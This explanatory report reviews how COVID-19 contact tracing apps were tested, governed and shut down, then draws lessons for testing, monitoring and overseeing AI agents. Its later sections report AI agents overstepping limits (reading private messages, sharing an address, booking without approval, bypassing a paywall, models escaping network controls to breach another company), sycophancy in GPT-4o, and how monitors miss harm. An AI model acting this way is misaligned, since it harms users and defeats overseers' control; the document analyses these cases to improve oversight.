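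Suppose the government had sorted the 338 districts into 169 similar pairs and tossed a coin to decide which district in each pair got the app on 24 September and which got it four weeks later. Careful or wealthy districts would then have been no more likely than others to go first. If case numbers within a pair typically differed by around 40% for unrelated reasons, those differences would average out across 169 pairs to within about six percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a 13% reduction from a 24% one, using only the case counts that the government already published for each district.

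Commuting would still have biased the result. Some infections averted in one district would have shown up as fewer cases in the next, making the app look less effective than it was. Larger areas would have reduced this bias but left fewer pairs to compare. Four weeks would also have been short, because changes in transmission took about eight days to appear in the case counts. The trial would have delayed the app by a month for half the country, though in hindsight the app did the least good in that month, with its threshold set wrong. If the trial had found no benefit, someone might have checked the threshold.

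Other experiments would not have delayed anyone. Researchers could have run the German study, in which small payments raised uptake, across whole districts and then compared the districts' case numbers. The NHS could also have given a random tenth of phones a lower threshold and counted how many more infected people received an alert. The anonymous daily reports would have been enough for that if each one had recorded the phone's threshold.

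All of these options require someone to decide before launch what would count as success. *Lessons from the App Store* (Mevsimler, 2023) reviewed pandemic technologies for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI. It found that governments released contact tracing apps and vaccine certificates without a clear idea of what evidence would show that they worked, according to Biometric Update's *We will never know exactly how effective digital health passes were*.

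### Arriving too late

The main criticism in the Oxford white paper, published on the same day as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on testing and tracing, is that the apps came too late. Developers built Bluetooth apps quickly, but problems of trust, privacy, fairness and integration with health services took longer to solve. Many apps therefore missed the first wave and appeared only after doctors had better treatments. Kendall, who led the writing, argues that the tools were missing when they could have done the most good, and that governments should prepare them between pandemics. She and Fraser helped to create the British app and now run research in this field, so they have an interest in governments investing in such tools, but the gap in death rates between the Alpha and Delta waves supports their argument.

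An earlier app would also have needed earlier tests. Community testing in the UK stopped in March 2020, and Hits Radio reports that the Inquiry blamed a lack of coordinated laboratory capacity. According to the Isle of Wight study's timeline, testing did not open to everyone over five until 18 May. An app launched in March would have had very few positive results to act on. It could have relied on reported symptoms instead, as the Isle of Wight version did, but it would then also have alerted contacts of people who only had a cough. The white paper suggests symptom-based alerts and rapid home tests for this stage of an epidemic, when laboratories cannot keep up.

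## Who could change, restrict or shut down the apps?

Few governments had full control of the national apps they launched. In England and Wales, the health secretary could release the NHS app, change its alert threshold and close it, but Google and Apple decided what data it could collect. Norway's data protection regulator halted the country's first app two months after launch, against the wishes of the health authority that ran it. In Singapore, the police turned out to have access to records that ministers had said were only for contact tracing.

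### The companies' conditions

A government could release an app without the Google-Apple system, and VentureBeat's *Apple and Google prohibit location tracking in new contact tracing guidelines* reported in May 2020 that existing apps could continue. But apps without the system faced the Bluetooth limits that had severely impaired the first NHS app on iPhones, so a government that wanted reliable detection had to accept the companies' terms.

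Google (2020) issued its terms on 4 May. The main conditions were:

- Only a government health authority could publish an app, normally one per country.
- The authority could use the app only against COVID-19. Google specifically ruled out law enforcement and punishing people who broke quarantine.
- Users had to consent first, could uninstall the app or turn off its notifications, and did not have to give personal data to get alerts.
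- The app could not ask for the phone's location or collect the codes it had received from other phones, which ruled out a centralised design.

Apple's rules were similar. Apple (2020) told American state attorneys general, who had complained about privacy in tracing apps, that it verified each health authority before letting it offer an app on the joint system. Other tracing apps needed a government's endorsement, but Apple could still reject an endorsed app. In May 2020 it rejected one that Daly City, California, had endorsed, because the developer had added advertisements and a charge for removing them. Apple approved the app again in June, on the day the developer submitted a version without them.

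Apple and Google did not change their system to suit governments that wanted central records. In June 2020 Singapore's minister for digital policy, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament that talks with Apple had not solved the problems Singapore's app had on iPhones. A month later an Australian minister blamed the failure of Australia's app, COVIDSafe, on the companies' unwillingness to make their system work with it. That was only partly fair, because Australia could have adopted the system as it stood. Its deputy chief medical officer had ruled this out because no human would decide whom to alert.

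### The blocked update

When users of the second NHS app checked in at a venue, their phones stored the visit for 21 days. If officials identified an outbreak at a venue, they sent its details to every phone, and each phone checked them against its stored visits. This worked only for outbreaks officials had already found, so the health department planned an update that would ask users who tested positive to upload their lists of visits.

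The update was due on 8 April 2021, just before English pubs reopened for outdoor service. *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles* (Meyer, 2021) reported on 12 April that Apple and Google had blocked it. 9to5Google (2021) attributed the decision to their ban on sharing a user's location data with health authorities, which applied even though uploading was optional. The department described the feature as "delayed" and kept the existing version running. Silicon Republic's *Why have Apple and Google blocked the NHS Covid app update?* noted that Scotland had avoided the problem by putting check-ins in a separate app.

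The privacy case for the block is substantial. The health department acknowledged in its own policy on sensitive data that a venue someone had visited might indicate their religion, politics, trade union membership or sexual orientation. The companies also offered the system to very different governments, and a flat ban meant they did not have to judge which ones to trust with location data. The department had also known about the rule for 11 months.

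However, the update would have collected less personal information than the paper alternative. Visitors without the app had to leave their names and phone numbers at the door, while app users would have uploaded a list of venues, and only if they agreed. Ministers, unlike Google and Apple, answer to Parliament for infections that tracers miss. Apple had told the attorneys general that, for other apps, sharing location was "solely up to the user", but users of the NHS app did not get that choice.

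Google's terms also listed the purposes for which health authorities could use the data, yet stated that Google had "no role in determining the purposes" and made the authorities solely responsible for obeying data protection law. For governments other than the US federal government, the terms deliberately left open which country's law and courts would settle a dispute. A health authority that disagreed with a refusal could negotiate or give up the system.

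The lack of independent review is a stronger objection than the ban on collecting location data. The ban was reasonable, and Scotland's separate app shows that a government could still trace contacts through venues. But only the companies decided whether an exception was justified, and Google reserved the right in its terms to permit exceptions to the limit of one app per country.

### Norway's regulator

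Norway launched its first app, Smittestopp ("infection stop"), on 16 April 2020. It tracked each user's movements by GPS and detected nearby phones by Bluetooth. *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* (2021), an article in the Oslo Law Review, reports that every phone uploaded this data to a central store every 20 minutes, whether or not its owner was infected. The app recorded phones up to ten metres away, although only those within two metres counted as close contacts. The store kept locations for 30 days, but tracers needed only 14.

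On 12 June the regulator sent the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, which ran the app, a 20-page warning that it intended to impose a temporary ban, according to Healthcare IT News' *Norway contact tracing app temporarily banned*. The regulator's own statements appear in the EDPB's *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app* (2020), a page from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national regulators. They argue that the app was no longer proportionate, meaning that its benefits did not justify the intrusion:

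- Only about 14% of people aged 16 or over were using it, enough to cover about 2% of their encounters.
- So few Norwegians were infected that the institute could not check whether alerts went to the right people.
- The institute had not shown why it needed GPS, when several other European apps used only Bluetooth.
- Users could not accept contact tracing without also agreeing to analysis and research.
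- The institute was still working on a way to anonymise the data for that analysis, but the app was already collecting it.

The Norwegian Institute of Public Health stopped collecting data on 16 June and promised to delete what it held. In *NIPH stops collection of personal data in Smittestopp* (2020), its director, Camilla Stoltenberg, objected that stopping would weaken the country's defences against a new wave. Her objection had merit, because low infection rates made the app hard to validate, and a regulator that demands proof of benefit during a lull could stop almost any new tool before it is needed.

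But the institute did not need everyone's data to run its test. Alerts worked in only three municipalities, yet the app also collected locations from users in the other 353, who received no alerts. The regulator could have justified its intervention on that ground alone.

A formal ban followed that summer, and the government cancelled the app in September. Its replacement, also called Smittestopp, used the Google-Apple system and launched on 21 December. The Oslo article calls it "harmless, but probably useless". It also criticises the government for authorising the first app by decree on 27 March without public consultation, although the launch was still three weeks away. The data protection assessment, which should have identified risks, mostly justified choices the developers had already made.

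Britain's regulator, the ICO, never banned an app, but it advised the health department during development. *Protecting privacy during a pandemic* (Hulme, 2023), by the ICO's director of regulatory assurance, describes this work as "less glamorous, but very effective". This is the ICO's view of itself, but the concerns it raised about the first NHS app in June 2020 reached officials while they could still change course.

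### Laws and assurances

Australia passed a law specifically for its app, COVIDSafe. When the app launched on 26 April 2020, the government issued temporary rules under its biosecurity powers. On 6 May it introduced a bill to replace them, which Parliament passed that month. The law made it an offence to force people to use the app or to upload their contacts, even after they had registered and tested positive. It also restricted what officials could do with the data and required them to delete the central records once the app was no longer needed.

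British parliamentarians wanted something similar. On 7 May Harman, who chaired Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, sent Hancock a draft bill, arguing that his written assurances about privacy "would be better in bespoke legislation". According to PublicTechnology's *MPs and peers call for urgent data-protection law for contact-tracing app*, the bill defined how the government could use the data and banned every other use. It also created a "privacy tsar" to handle complaints and required the data to be deleted after the pandemic.

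Hancock (2020) replied on 21 May. Computer Weekly's *Hancock to Harman* (2020) reports that he refused because he considered existing data protection law sufficient. The government relied instead on a general power in the NHS Act 2006, which lets the health secretary take any steps they consider appropriate to protect public health. The same power covered the app's automated decisions.

Four weeks later Hancock gave up the central database, which removed much of the danger the bill addressed. After that, Google's and Apple's terms provided some of the protections Harman had sought from Parliament, including the ban on police use. But the companies could change those terms without asking Parliament, and the terms did not create an official to handle complaints.

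Events in Singapore soon supported Harman's argument. Balakrishnan and others had assured the public that TraceTogether data would be used only for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021 a junior minister told parliament that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations under the Criminal Procedure Code, the country's general law on police powers. The next day Balakrishnan said that, to the best of his knowledge, the police had done so once, in a murder case.

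The government had known about this since the previous October, when a member of the public asked about it, and officials spent the months until January considering whether to exempt the app from the code. Meanwhile they kept urging people to join, and uptake passed 70% on 23 December. Many people therefore signed up relying on a promise that the government knew was in doubt.

In February parliament passed a law limiting police use to serious crimes such as murder and terrorism. The law was clearer than the earlier position but weaker than the original promise. By January 2022 only about 3,000 users, or 0.056%, had deregistered, and some of those had died or moved abroad. This figure is a poor measure of public trust, because by then people needed the app or a token to enter most public places.

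### Advice from an app, orders from a tracer

In England, the law required Tom to isolate if an NHS or council official told him he was a close contact of Maya, but not if the app told him. *The Health Protection (Coronavirus, Restrictions) (Self-Isolation) (England) Regulations 2020* set this rule and took effect on 28 September, four days after the second NHS app launched.

| | Call from a human tracer | Alert from the app |
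|---|---|---|
| Status | Legal duty | Advice |
| Penalty for going out | £1,000, rising to £10,000 for repeat offences | None |
| Employer | Committed an offence by knowingly letting the person come to work | No equivalent duty |
| £500 payment for people on low incomes | Available from 28 September 2020 | Available from 10 December 2020 |
| If it was a mistake | Officials could withdraw the notice, which then counted as never given | The user could ring a helpline or ignore the alert |

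The most practical reason for the difference was that officials did not know whom the app had alerted, so they could not have fined anyone for ignoring an alert. Google's terms would also have forbidden them to try. Fred Philpott, a barrister writing in the New Law Journal (2021), suggested that the evidence also mattered, because a tracer's call rested on a clearer link between two people. His example was two customers who checked in at the same pub half an hour apart and sat in different areas. That example concerns venue alerts, which were rarer and cruder than Bluetooth alerts, but Bluetooth alerts were uncertain too.

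The app told people, "You need to self-isolate," without making it obvious whether the law required this. Hancock had said in September 2020 that it did not, but the Bingham Centre's *The Contact Tracing Self-Isolation Regime in England*, a study by a rule-of-law research institute, found that the government consistently suggested otherwise. Philpott thought the confusion was "probably intended". The confusion may have kept some infected people at home. It also meant that someone in Tom's position could lose ten days' pay by obeying an instruction he was free to ignore, without the protection against his employer that a tracer's call would have given him.

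Alerts could also lead to restrictions in other ways. In Wales, a user who applied for a support payment after an alert came under a legal duty to isolate, even if the application failed. In Singapore in May 2021, a driving school and two cruise lines reportedly turned away customers whose app displayed "possible exposure". The health ministry considered these people low-risk and had not restricted them. The cruise lines later dropped the ban or replaced it with advice to postpone.

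### Challenging an alert

The GDPR, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, gives people rights over decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 22 requires safeguards such as the chance to contest the decision and have a person review it. In its October 2021 assessment, the UK government called it "arguable" whether the article covered the NHS app. By 2023 the app's privacy notice stated that the article did not cover the app. In both documents the government committed to comply anyway.

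Users who doubted an alert could ring NHS 111, the health service's advice line. If a caller had not been near anyone for a long time, the operator might tell them they did not need to isolate, but the operator could rely only on the caller's account. Since the department could not identify users, it could not correct a record or answer most requests for a copy of someone's data.

Northern Ireland's app offered a similar service. Its impact assessment, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026), promised users that they could "contest the decision" by phone in office hours. Staff would have "no way of knowing with whom, where or when" the contact had happened. They could explain how alerts worked and, if the caller was still unhappy, suggest seeing a doctor. This was closer to a support line than to an appeal. Because the alert was only advice, the user's real remedy was to ignore it, which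 was lawful in England, though many people didn't know that.

Users could prevent a mistaken alert only by pausing contact tracing, for instance while working as a barber in protective equipment. Officials had a broader tool, which the government's assessment called a "circuit breaker". It would automatically stop alerts if test results looked unreliable or the app was about to send a very large number of people home, but the assessment stated that the first release would not use it.

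### How the apps ended

The American attorneys general had asked Apple to promise to remove every tracing app when the national emergency ended. Apple declined to set the date and replied that governments were best placed to decide when the apps were no longer necessary. Most governments decided late, after people had largely stopped using the apps or the rules that made them useful had ended.

| App | End | Trigger | Data |
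|---|---|---|---|
| Smittestopp (first version) | Stopped collecting data in June 2020, cancelled that September | The regulator's notice | The institute undertook to delete all central records |
| COVIDSafe | August 2022 | A new government, after the app had found two cases | The 2020 law required deletion of central records |
| TraceTogether | Switched off in February 2023, closed in January 2024 | The government judged it no longer necessary | The government announced that it had deleted the data from its servers |
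| Second NHS app | 27 April 2023 | Falling use and the end of restrictions | The department kept the anonymous reports |

The NHS app lost its functions gradually. Venue check-ins and England's isolation payments both ended in February 2022. The number of phones with the app installed fell from almost 18 million in July 2021 to 8.3 million by the end of October 2022, but the app kept sending alerts for another six months.

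The decentralised NHS app left more data behind than the centralised ones, because the department did not regard the app's anonymous reports as personal data. Phones and servers deleted the contact tracing keys after 14 days. The department set a retention period of eight years for records used to hold public bodies to account, and 20 years, followed by a review, for anonymous records used to monitor disease. Former users cannot have their reports deleted, because nobody can tell which ones are theirs.

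The department called the risk of identifying a user from a combination such as phone model, software version and postcode district "negligible to non-existent". Yet Ferretti and colleagues had used the same combination to single out individual users' records, though not their names, in their study of seven million contacts. Someone with access to the data who already knew a person's phone model, software version and postcode district could in principle find that person's records for a day.

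## What does the record imply for testing and monitoring AI agents?

Developers of AI agents, like those of the contact tracing apps, should test the exact version the public will use, from the first input to the final action, and decide before release what numbers a working system should produce. The teams behind COCOA and the second NHS app did neither before launching or updating them. Agents also need far larger tests than the apps did, because they can fail in many more ways.

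### How far the comparison holds

Agents have already reached the scale of the national apps. Meta's personal agent, Muse, can negotiate sales and book travel for its user. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October 2026. At its peak, the second NHS app had contact tracing switched on in 13.9 million phones.

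Contact tracing apps and AI agents both run as millions of copies of one system, so every copy shares the same mistakes. A wrong exposure threshold in an app led to misjudged cases across all its users, while a careless human tracer affects only their own cases. Repairs are also quick, because one update can correct every copy.

Agents also depend on platforms that other companies control. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Reuters, 2026) describes an internal post in which a Meta employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, although she had not given it access to other apps. *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Reuters reproduced this with help from Signal staff and the AI Now Institute. On an Android phone, Muse read the messages through its permission to see notifications,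 which a Meta employee found was on by default. On a Mac, Muse got to the messages through screenshots and Apple's accessibility features. It could not read them on an iPhone, so a team that tested only on iPhones would have missed the problem.

Another similarity is that users often cannot tell what went wrong. For example, Muse added two bank balances to an employee's chat about fishing weather. Reuters could not establish whether such messages exposed other people's data or were invented. A member of Meta's AI team told colleagues that built-in prompts pushed Muse to contact users between sessions, and that it seemed to make up messages in response.

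Meta called the episodes isolated incidents and said it had fixed many of them. But even a low rate of incidents can affect many people. Reuters saw more than two dozen posts. If 24 of them described separate incidents and all 66,775 Meta employees used Muse, that would be about one incident for every 2,800 users, or 3,600 among 10 million. The true rate could be higher, because many employees probably did not use Muse or did not report problems, or lower, because staff may have had less finished versions.

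The comparison is weaker for what the systems can do. A contact tracing app applied a fixed rule to a few numbers, and a tester could work out the right answer by hand, as with Tom's 17 weighted minutes on the train. An agent chooses from an open-ended range of actions and may respond differently to the same request made twice. Its behaviour can also change whenever the developer updates the model or its instructions. People also try to misuse agents. Attackers could make a tracing app send a false alert, but someone who misleads an agent, perhaps with instructions hidden in a web page, might get it to spend money or reveal private data.

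Deciding what counts as a failure is also harder for AI agents. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes how Muse agreed a price with a buyer on Facebook Marketplace, shared the seller's address and arranged a pickup, without the seller realising anyone was coming. It was unclear whether the seller had already given Muse permission to do this. In October, Curi and Isenstadt (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*, reported Anthropic's account that its model had pulled the data on its own. Georgia officials responded that the data was publicly available and that Claude had not entered the voter registration system, according to Compton (2026), in *Claude AI accessed publicly available Georgia voter data, Anthropic confirms*. Testers might disagree about whether this breach was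 serious or minor.

Agents are easier to test than contact tracing apps in one respect. Developers learn little from a small release of a contact tracing app, because both people in an encounter need it. An agent can do most of its work for one user even if nobody else has it, so a release to 1% of users produces useful evidence.

### COVI: a learned score with fixed advice

A Canadian proposal falls between the two kinds of system. *COVI White Paper* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2020) described an app that would use machine learning to estimate each user's risk of infection from their encounters, symptoms, medical conditions and occupation. Phones would also pass on changes in risk, so a user might get a warning when someone they had met developed symptoms, before that person had a test result.

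COVI was designed to estimate users' risk with a learned model, but it would choose its responses from messages that public health authorities had approved in advance, such as advice to get tested. It would not show users their risk level. These restrictions limit the harm a bad estimate can do. An agent's developer can do something similar by letting the agent draft any message but requiring the user's approval before it sends one.

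A learned score is harder to check than a fixed rule because no single case has an obviously correct answer. If COVI gave Tom a 10% risk and he turned out to be healthy, the estimate might still have been right, so testers would have to look at groups. Among 1,000 users with a 10% estimate, about 100 should be infected, and 200 infections would show that the app was underestimating risk. That check requires testing people whether or not they feel ill, which the NHS app's evaluators could not do.

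*In Response to Mila's Proposal for a Contact Tracing App* (2020), by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, identified several gaps in the plan. Mila, the Montreal research institute developing the app, had trained the model on simulated data and had not yet released the app's code or the data used to train its simulators. It did not appear to have tested whether the app's advice changed what people did. Users might under-report symptoms, and it was unclear whether the app would track its false positives and learn from them. The paper proposed a public dashboard showing how often the app was right and wrong.

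These criticisms were fair, although no developer could have had real data on such an app before releasing it. Bengio and colleagues planned to retrain the model on data from users who agreed to share it. The institute also noted that the app's own predictions could distort this data. For example, if people with high estimates stayed at home or took more tests than others, the model would be learning partly from the effects of its own advice.

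The test never took place. The Canadian government declined to endorse COVI and promoted a different app. In July 2020, the team announced that it would not release COVI to the public, to avoid splitting users between two apps.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a developer gives an agent 30,000 test tasks and finds no harmful failures. If the agent fails at random on a share p of tasks, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

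(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The rule gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. The table applies the rule to an agent that carries out 10 million tasks a day, one for each Muse account in Meta's October count.

| Test tasks without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
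|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

To rule out more than one failure a day, the developer would need to run 30 million tasks without a failure, which is as many as the public would run in three days of full use. The number of tasks needed is manageable for common and moderately rare harms. For very rare harms, most of the evidence will come from the agent's users, whether or not the developer plans for it.

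The rule also depends on conditions that real tests seldom meet:

- The tasks must resemble what users will ask for. Running 300 tasks 100 times each gives 30,000 results but covers only 300 situations.
- The graders must recognise a failure when they see one. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 6/n.
- The agent must stay the same. After an update, the old result is at best indirect evidence about the new version.
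- Nobody may be searching for failures. An attacker who finds the one request in 10,000 that works can send it all day.

Catching the three silent faults in the 2020 apps did not require a test of this size, because each fault affected every phone or every phone of one type. Agent developers need both a few complete runs on each platform, to catch faults that affect everyone, and thousands of varied tasks, to catch rare ones.

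### Why most of a monitor's flags are wrong

Since testing cannot rule out rare failures, a developer also has to look for them after release. A monitor is software, often another AI model, that checks an agent's sessions and flags any that look harmful. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 sessions is harmful, and that the monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On a day with 10 million sessions, the results would be:

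| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 99,990 | 100,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,899,010 | 9,899,110 |

Only 900 of the 100,890 flags are correct, or 0.9%, which is worse than the NHS app's 6%. The monitor wrongly flags only 1% of harmless sessions, but harmful sessions are so rare that these false flags outnumber all of them.

If a person spent five minutes on each flag, the reviews would take about 8,400 hours a day, the full-time work of more than 1,000 people. Raising the monitor's threshold would cut false flags but miss more harm, the same tradeoff the health authorities faced. For half of the flags to be correct while the monitor still caught 90% of the harm, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 11,000 harmless sessions.

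A second, more careful check of the flagged sessions would help. If it also caught 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would flag 810 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so nearly half of its flags would be correct. That assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but two monitors built on similar models would probably misclassify many of the same sessions.

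How accurate flags need to be also depends on what happens after them. Closing someone's account when 99% of flags are wrong would be indefensible. Asking the user to confirm an action is much less disruptive, and in this example the agent would ask in about 1% of sessions. One Meta employee complained that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, which a confirmation request requiring one tap would have prevented. But if the agent asked too often, users would probably start approving without reading.

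### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

Having many users does not help if nobody measures the right thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

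OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened. The new version's results looked good on the company's standard test questions and in an A/B test with a small number of users, which compares how two versions do with different groups of people. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

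Part of the problem was that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that shaped the model, and the A/B test also used those ratings. People often give high ratings to answers that agree with them, so a model that had learned to please them would tend to do well in the test. A larger A/B test would have measured the same preference more precisely.

OpenAI saw within two days that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions late on the Sunday as a stopgap, and fully restoring the earlier version took about another 24 hours. The NHS app's wrong threshold lasted 35 days. One reason for the difference is that users could see the model's flattery on their screens, but nobody could see that an alert was missing. An agent can have both visible and hidden faults. Its user will notice an unwanted booking on a bank statement, but may never learn that the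 agent sent their address to a stranger.

Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the test results looked good. This is sensible, because only the human testers had found a warning sign. But the company must still judge how much weight to give a vague doubt against good test results and a release date.

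### Testing the version people use

Outside testers often cannot test the product that the public uses. Companies let programmers send requests directly to a model through an application programming interface (API), which is much quicker than typing into a chatbot but may leave out instructions, filters and other safeguards that the chatbot adds.

In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni put 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten American states to six AI models for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Of the 900 answers in English, 12% were outdated or inaccurate enough to mislead a voter, and another 16% left out something useful. In two answers, Meta's Muse Spark model gave the wrong date for Election Day. In Spanish, the misleading share was 18%. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes and disputes, so the rates are probably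 higher than the national average.

The researchers tested five of the six models through APIs, with web search on, and acknowledged that the consumer versions might have election safeguards that the APIs lacked. Companies have cited this kind of difference in their defence before. In an earlier test, reported in the Las Vegas Sun, experts rated half of the models' answers to voters' questions as inaccurate, and Meta's Llama 2 claimed that Californians could vote by text message. A Meta spokesperson replied that Llama 2 was a model for developers, which the public would not use for such questions.

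The objection is legitimate, but the consumer version is not necessarily better. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to the APIs and web versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within seconds of each other. Across seven systems and nine sets of questions, the APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between two successive versions of its model. Giving the APIs copies of the chatbots' hidden instructions and varying other settings did not reliably close the gap.

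The study's questions covered general knowledge, reasoning, bias and flattery, so the result cannot show whether a chatbot's election safeguards work. Where they could, the researchers also switched off web search, which voting answers rely on heavily. But API tests are less representative of chatbots when search is on. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI shopping advice, found that chatbots and their APIs displayed different web pages and different types of source.

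Testing the consumer product directly avoids the dispute. The States United Democracy Center, an American nonprofit, put questions submitted by people in six swing states to the free versions of ChatGPT and Google's AI search and collected nearly 1,000 answers, CyberScoop reported. States United's *AI and Elections* found that accuracy improved between 2025 and 2026, but ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its answers, and Google's AI in 55.6%.

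Testing chatbots from outside the company is slow. Wang and colleagues wrote a tool that types questions into chatbots automatically, and limited it to 150 questions every three hours to stay within the companies' rules. At that rate, 30,000 questions would take 25 days, and the company might change the product before the test ended. Outside testers can therefore measure common errors, such as wrong voting dates, but without the company's help they can seldom put a useful upper limit on how often rare errors occur.

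### What each safeguard would have caught in 2020

Current practice combines checks before release, a gradual launch, monitoring afterwards and some outside testing. OpenAI's 2025 account lists standard test questions, trials by expert staff, attempts by internal and outside testers to provoke harmful behaviour, and the small A/B test. OpenAI also planned an optional early version for volunteers. Each of these methods would have caught some of the apps' faults if someone had checked the right figure.

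| Safeguard | App fault it would probably have caught | What it would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Complete tests on each type of phone | The first NHS app missed nearly all contacts on iPhones | Locked phones, carried as people normally carry them |
| Gradual release | A COCOA update silenced Android phones | A count of alerts on updated and older versions |
| Live monitoring | The second NHS app's threshold was too high | An expected number of alerts for each positive test |
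| Outside testing | Phones misjudged distances on trams and buses | Access to the real system, and someone obliged to respond |

Gradual release works best for catching faults that an update introduces, because users with the older version provide a comparison. It would have been less help in catching the wrong NHS threshold, which was on every phone from the first day. Gradual release can also fail when developers misread the results, as OpenAI did after trying the GPT-4o update on a small group.

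Outside testing found faults in 2020, but the GitHub warning about COCOA went unheeded for two months. The research organisation AlgorithmWatch had a similar experience when it tested chatbots' answers about German state elections. Only Microsoft worked with AlgorithmWatch's researchers, who helped improve the company's safeguards. The researchers argued that API access alone does not allow realistic tests.

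Staged cases, like the fake infections on La Gomera, would also work for testing agent monitors. A developer can mix staged harmful sessions in with real ones and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 180 of 200, its catch rate is about 90%, plus or minus roughly four percentage points. The estimate holds only for harms that resemble the staged ones, so the writers of the staged sessions should keep adding examples from new incidents. They should also not be the people who built the monitor.

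## What does it imply for governing AI agents?

For most AI agents in late 2026, the developer decides when the agent acts without asking permission, which outsiders may examine it, and when to switch it off. Control of the contact tracing apps was more divided, among health ministers, phone companies and regulators.

Lawmakers have since written rules for AI, mainly for very powerful models and for decisions with serious consequences, such as hiring.

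| Rules | What they cover | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Listed uses such as recruitment, and AI built into regulated products | Listed uses from 2 December 2027, products from 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the models underneath chatbots and agents | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| UK law on automated decisions | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects and no meaningful human involvement | Since 5 February 2026 |
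| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Since 1 January 2026 |

The UK rules already apply to an agent that screens job applicants, and the EU's high-risk rules will apply from next December. An agent that books a flat or sells a sofa for its user largely falls outside both, even if the model it runs on is covered.

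### Who decides when an agent must ask?

Health authorities decided how long someone had to be near an infected person before being told to stay home. The equivalent for an AI agent is the list of actions it may take without the user's approval, which the developer usually writes.

A simple rule is to ask whenever a mistake would cost more, on average, than the interruption:

chance of a mistake × loss if it happens > cost of interrupting the user

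Suppose an agent misunderstands 2% of requests, and confirming an action costs the user about 10p in time and annoyance. For a non-refundable £300 booking, the expected loss from not asking is £6, so the agent should ask. For a calendar entry that takes £1 worth of effort to correct, the expected loss is 2p, so the agent should act without asking. This comparison doesn't work for losses that are hard to price, such as a stranger learning the user's address, and asking is the safer default there.

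The user bears the £300 loss, while the developer mostly notices whether customers find the agent annoying. Developers therefore have a reason to make agents check with users less often than users would want. A health secretary, by contrast, had to answer to the same public for both missed infections and needless quarantine.

The law barely addresses this choice for everyday errands. The EU will require human oversight of high-risk systems, but neither its AI Act nor California's law lists actions that need a user's approval. Britain's competition regulator issued guidance in March on complying with consumer law when using AI agents (Gray and Lethaby, 2026). Regulators could go further without choosing a threshold themselves, by requiring developers to publish their lists of actions that need approval and to keep payments and disclosures of personal details on them unless the user opts out.

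OpenAI has such a check for its own staff. Employees who use Codex, its programming agent, must generally also use Auto-Review, a tool that judges whether an operation looks dangerous and refers risky ones back to the person. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes this rule in its account of OpenAI's 18 November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*.

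Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person approving doesn't think about each decision. Under the UK rules, a recruiter's approval of an AI agent's rejections of job applicants every few seconds may not count as meaningful human involvement. Ministers can settle such cases by regulation, with Parliament's approval, so a future government could decide that such quick approval is enough.

### Who outside the company can inspect it?

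In 2020, Leith and Farrell had to work out the Google-Apple system's behaviour from the outside. Researchers who want to look inside an AI agent still mostly need an invitation from its developer.

OpenAI's November statement divides a model's life into research in an isolated environment, use by staff, and release to the public. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. An internal advisory group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outside parties test the most capable models before public release, and OpenAI publishes evaluation results. The company says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is not good enough.

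OpenAI tightened these requirements after a serious failure. In July, during an internal test of hacking skills, its models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a report on 26 August, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own. Having these outside reports is more useful than having only the company's account, but no law gave the two organisations a right to investigate.

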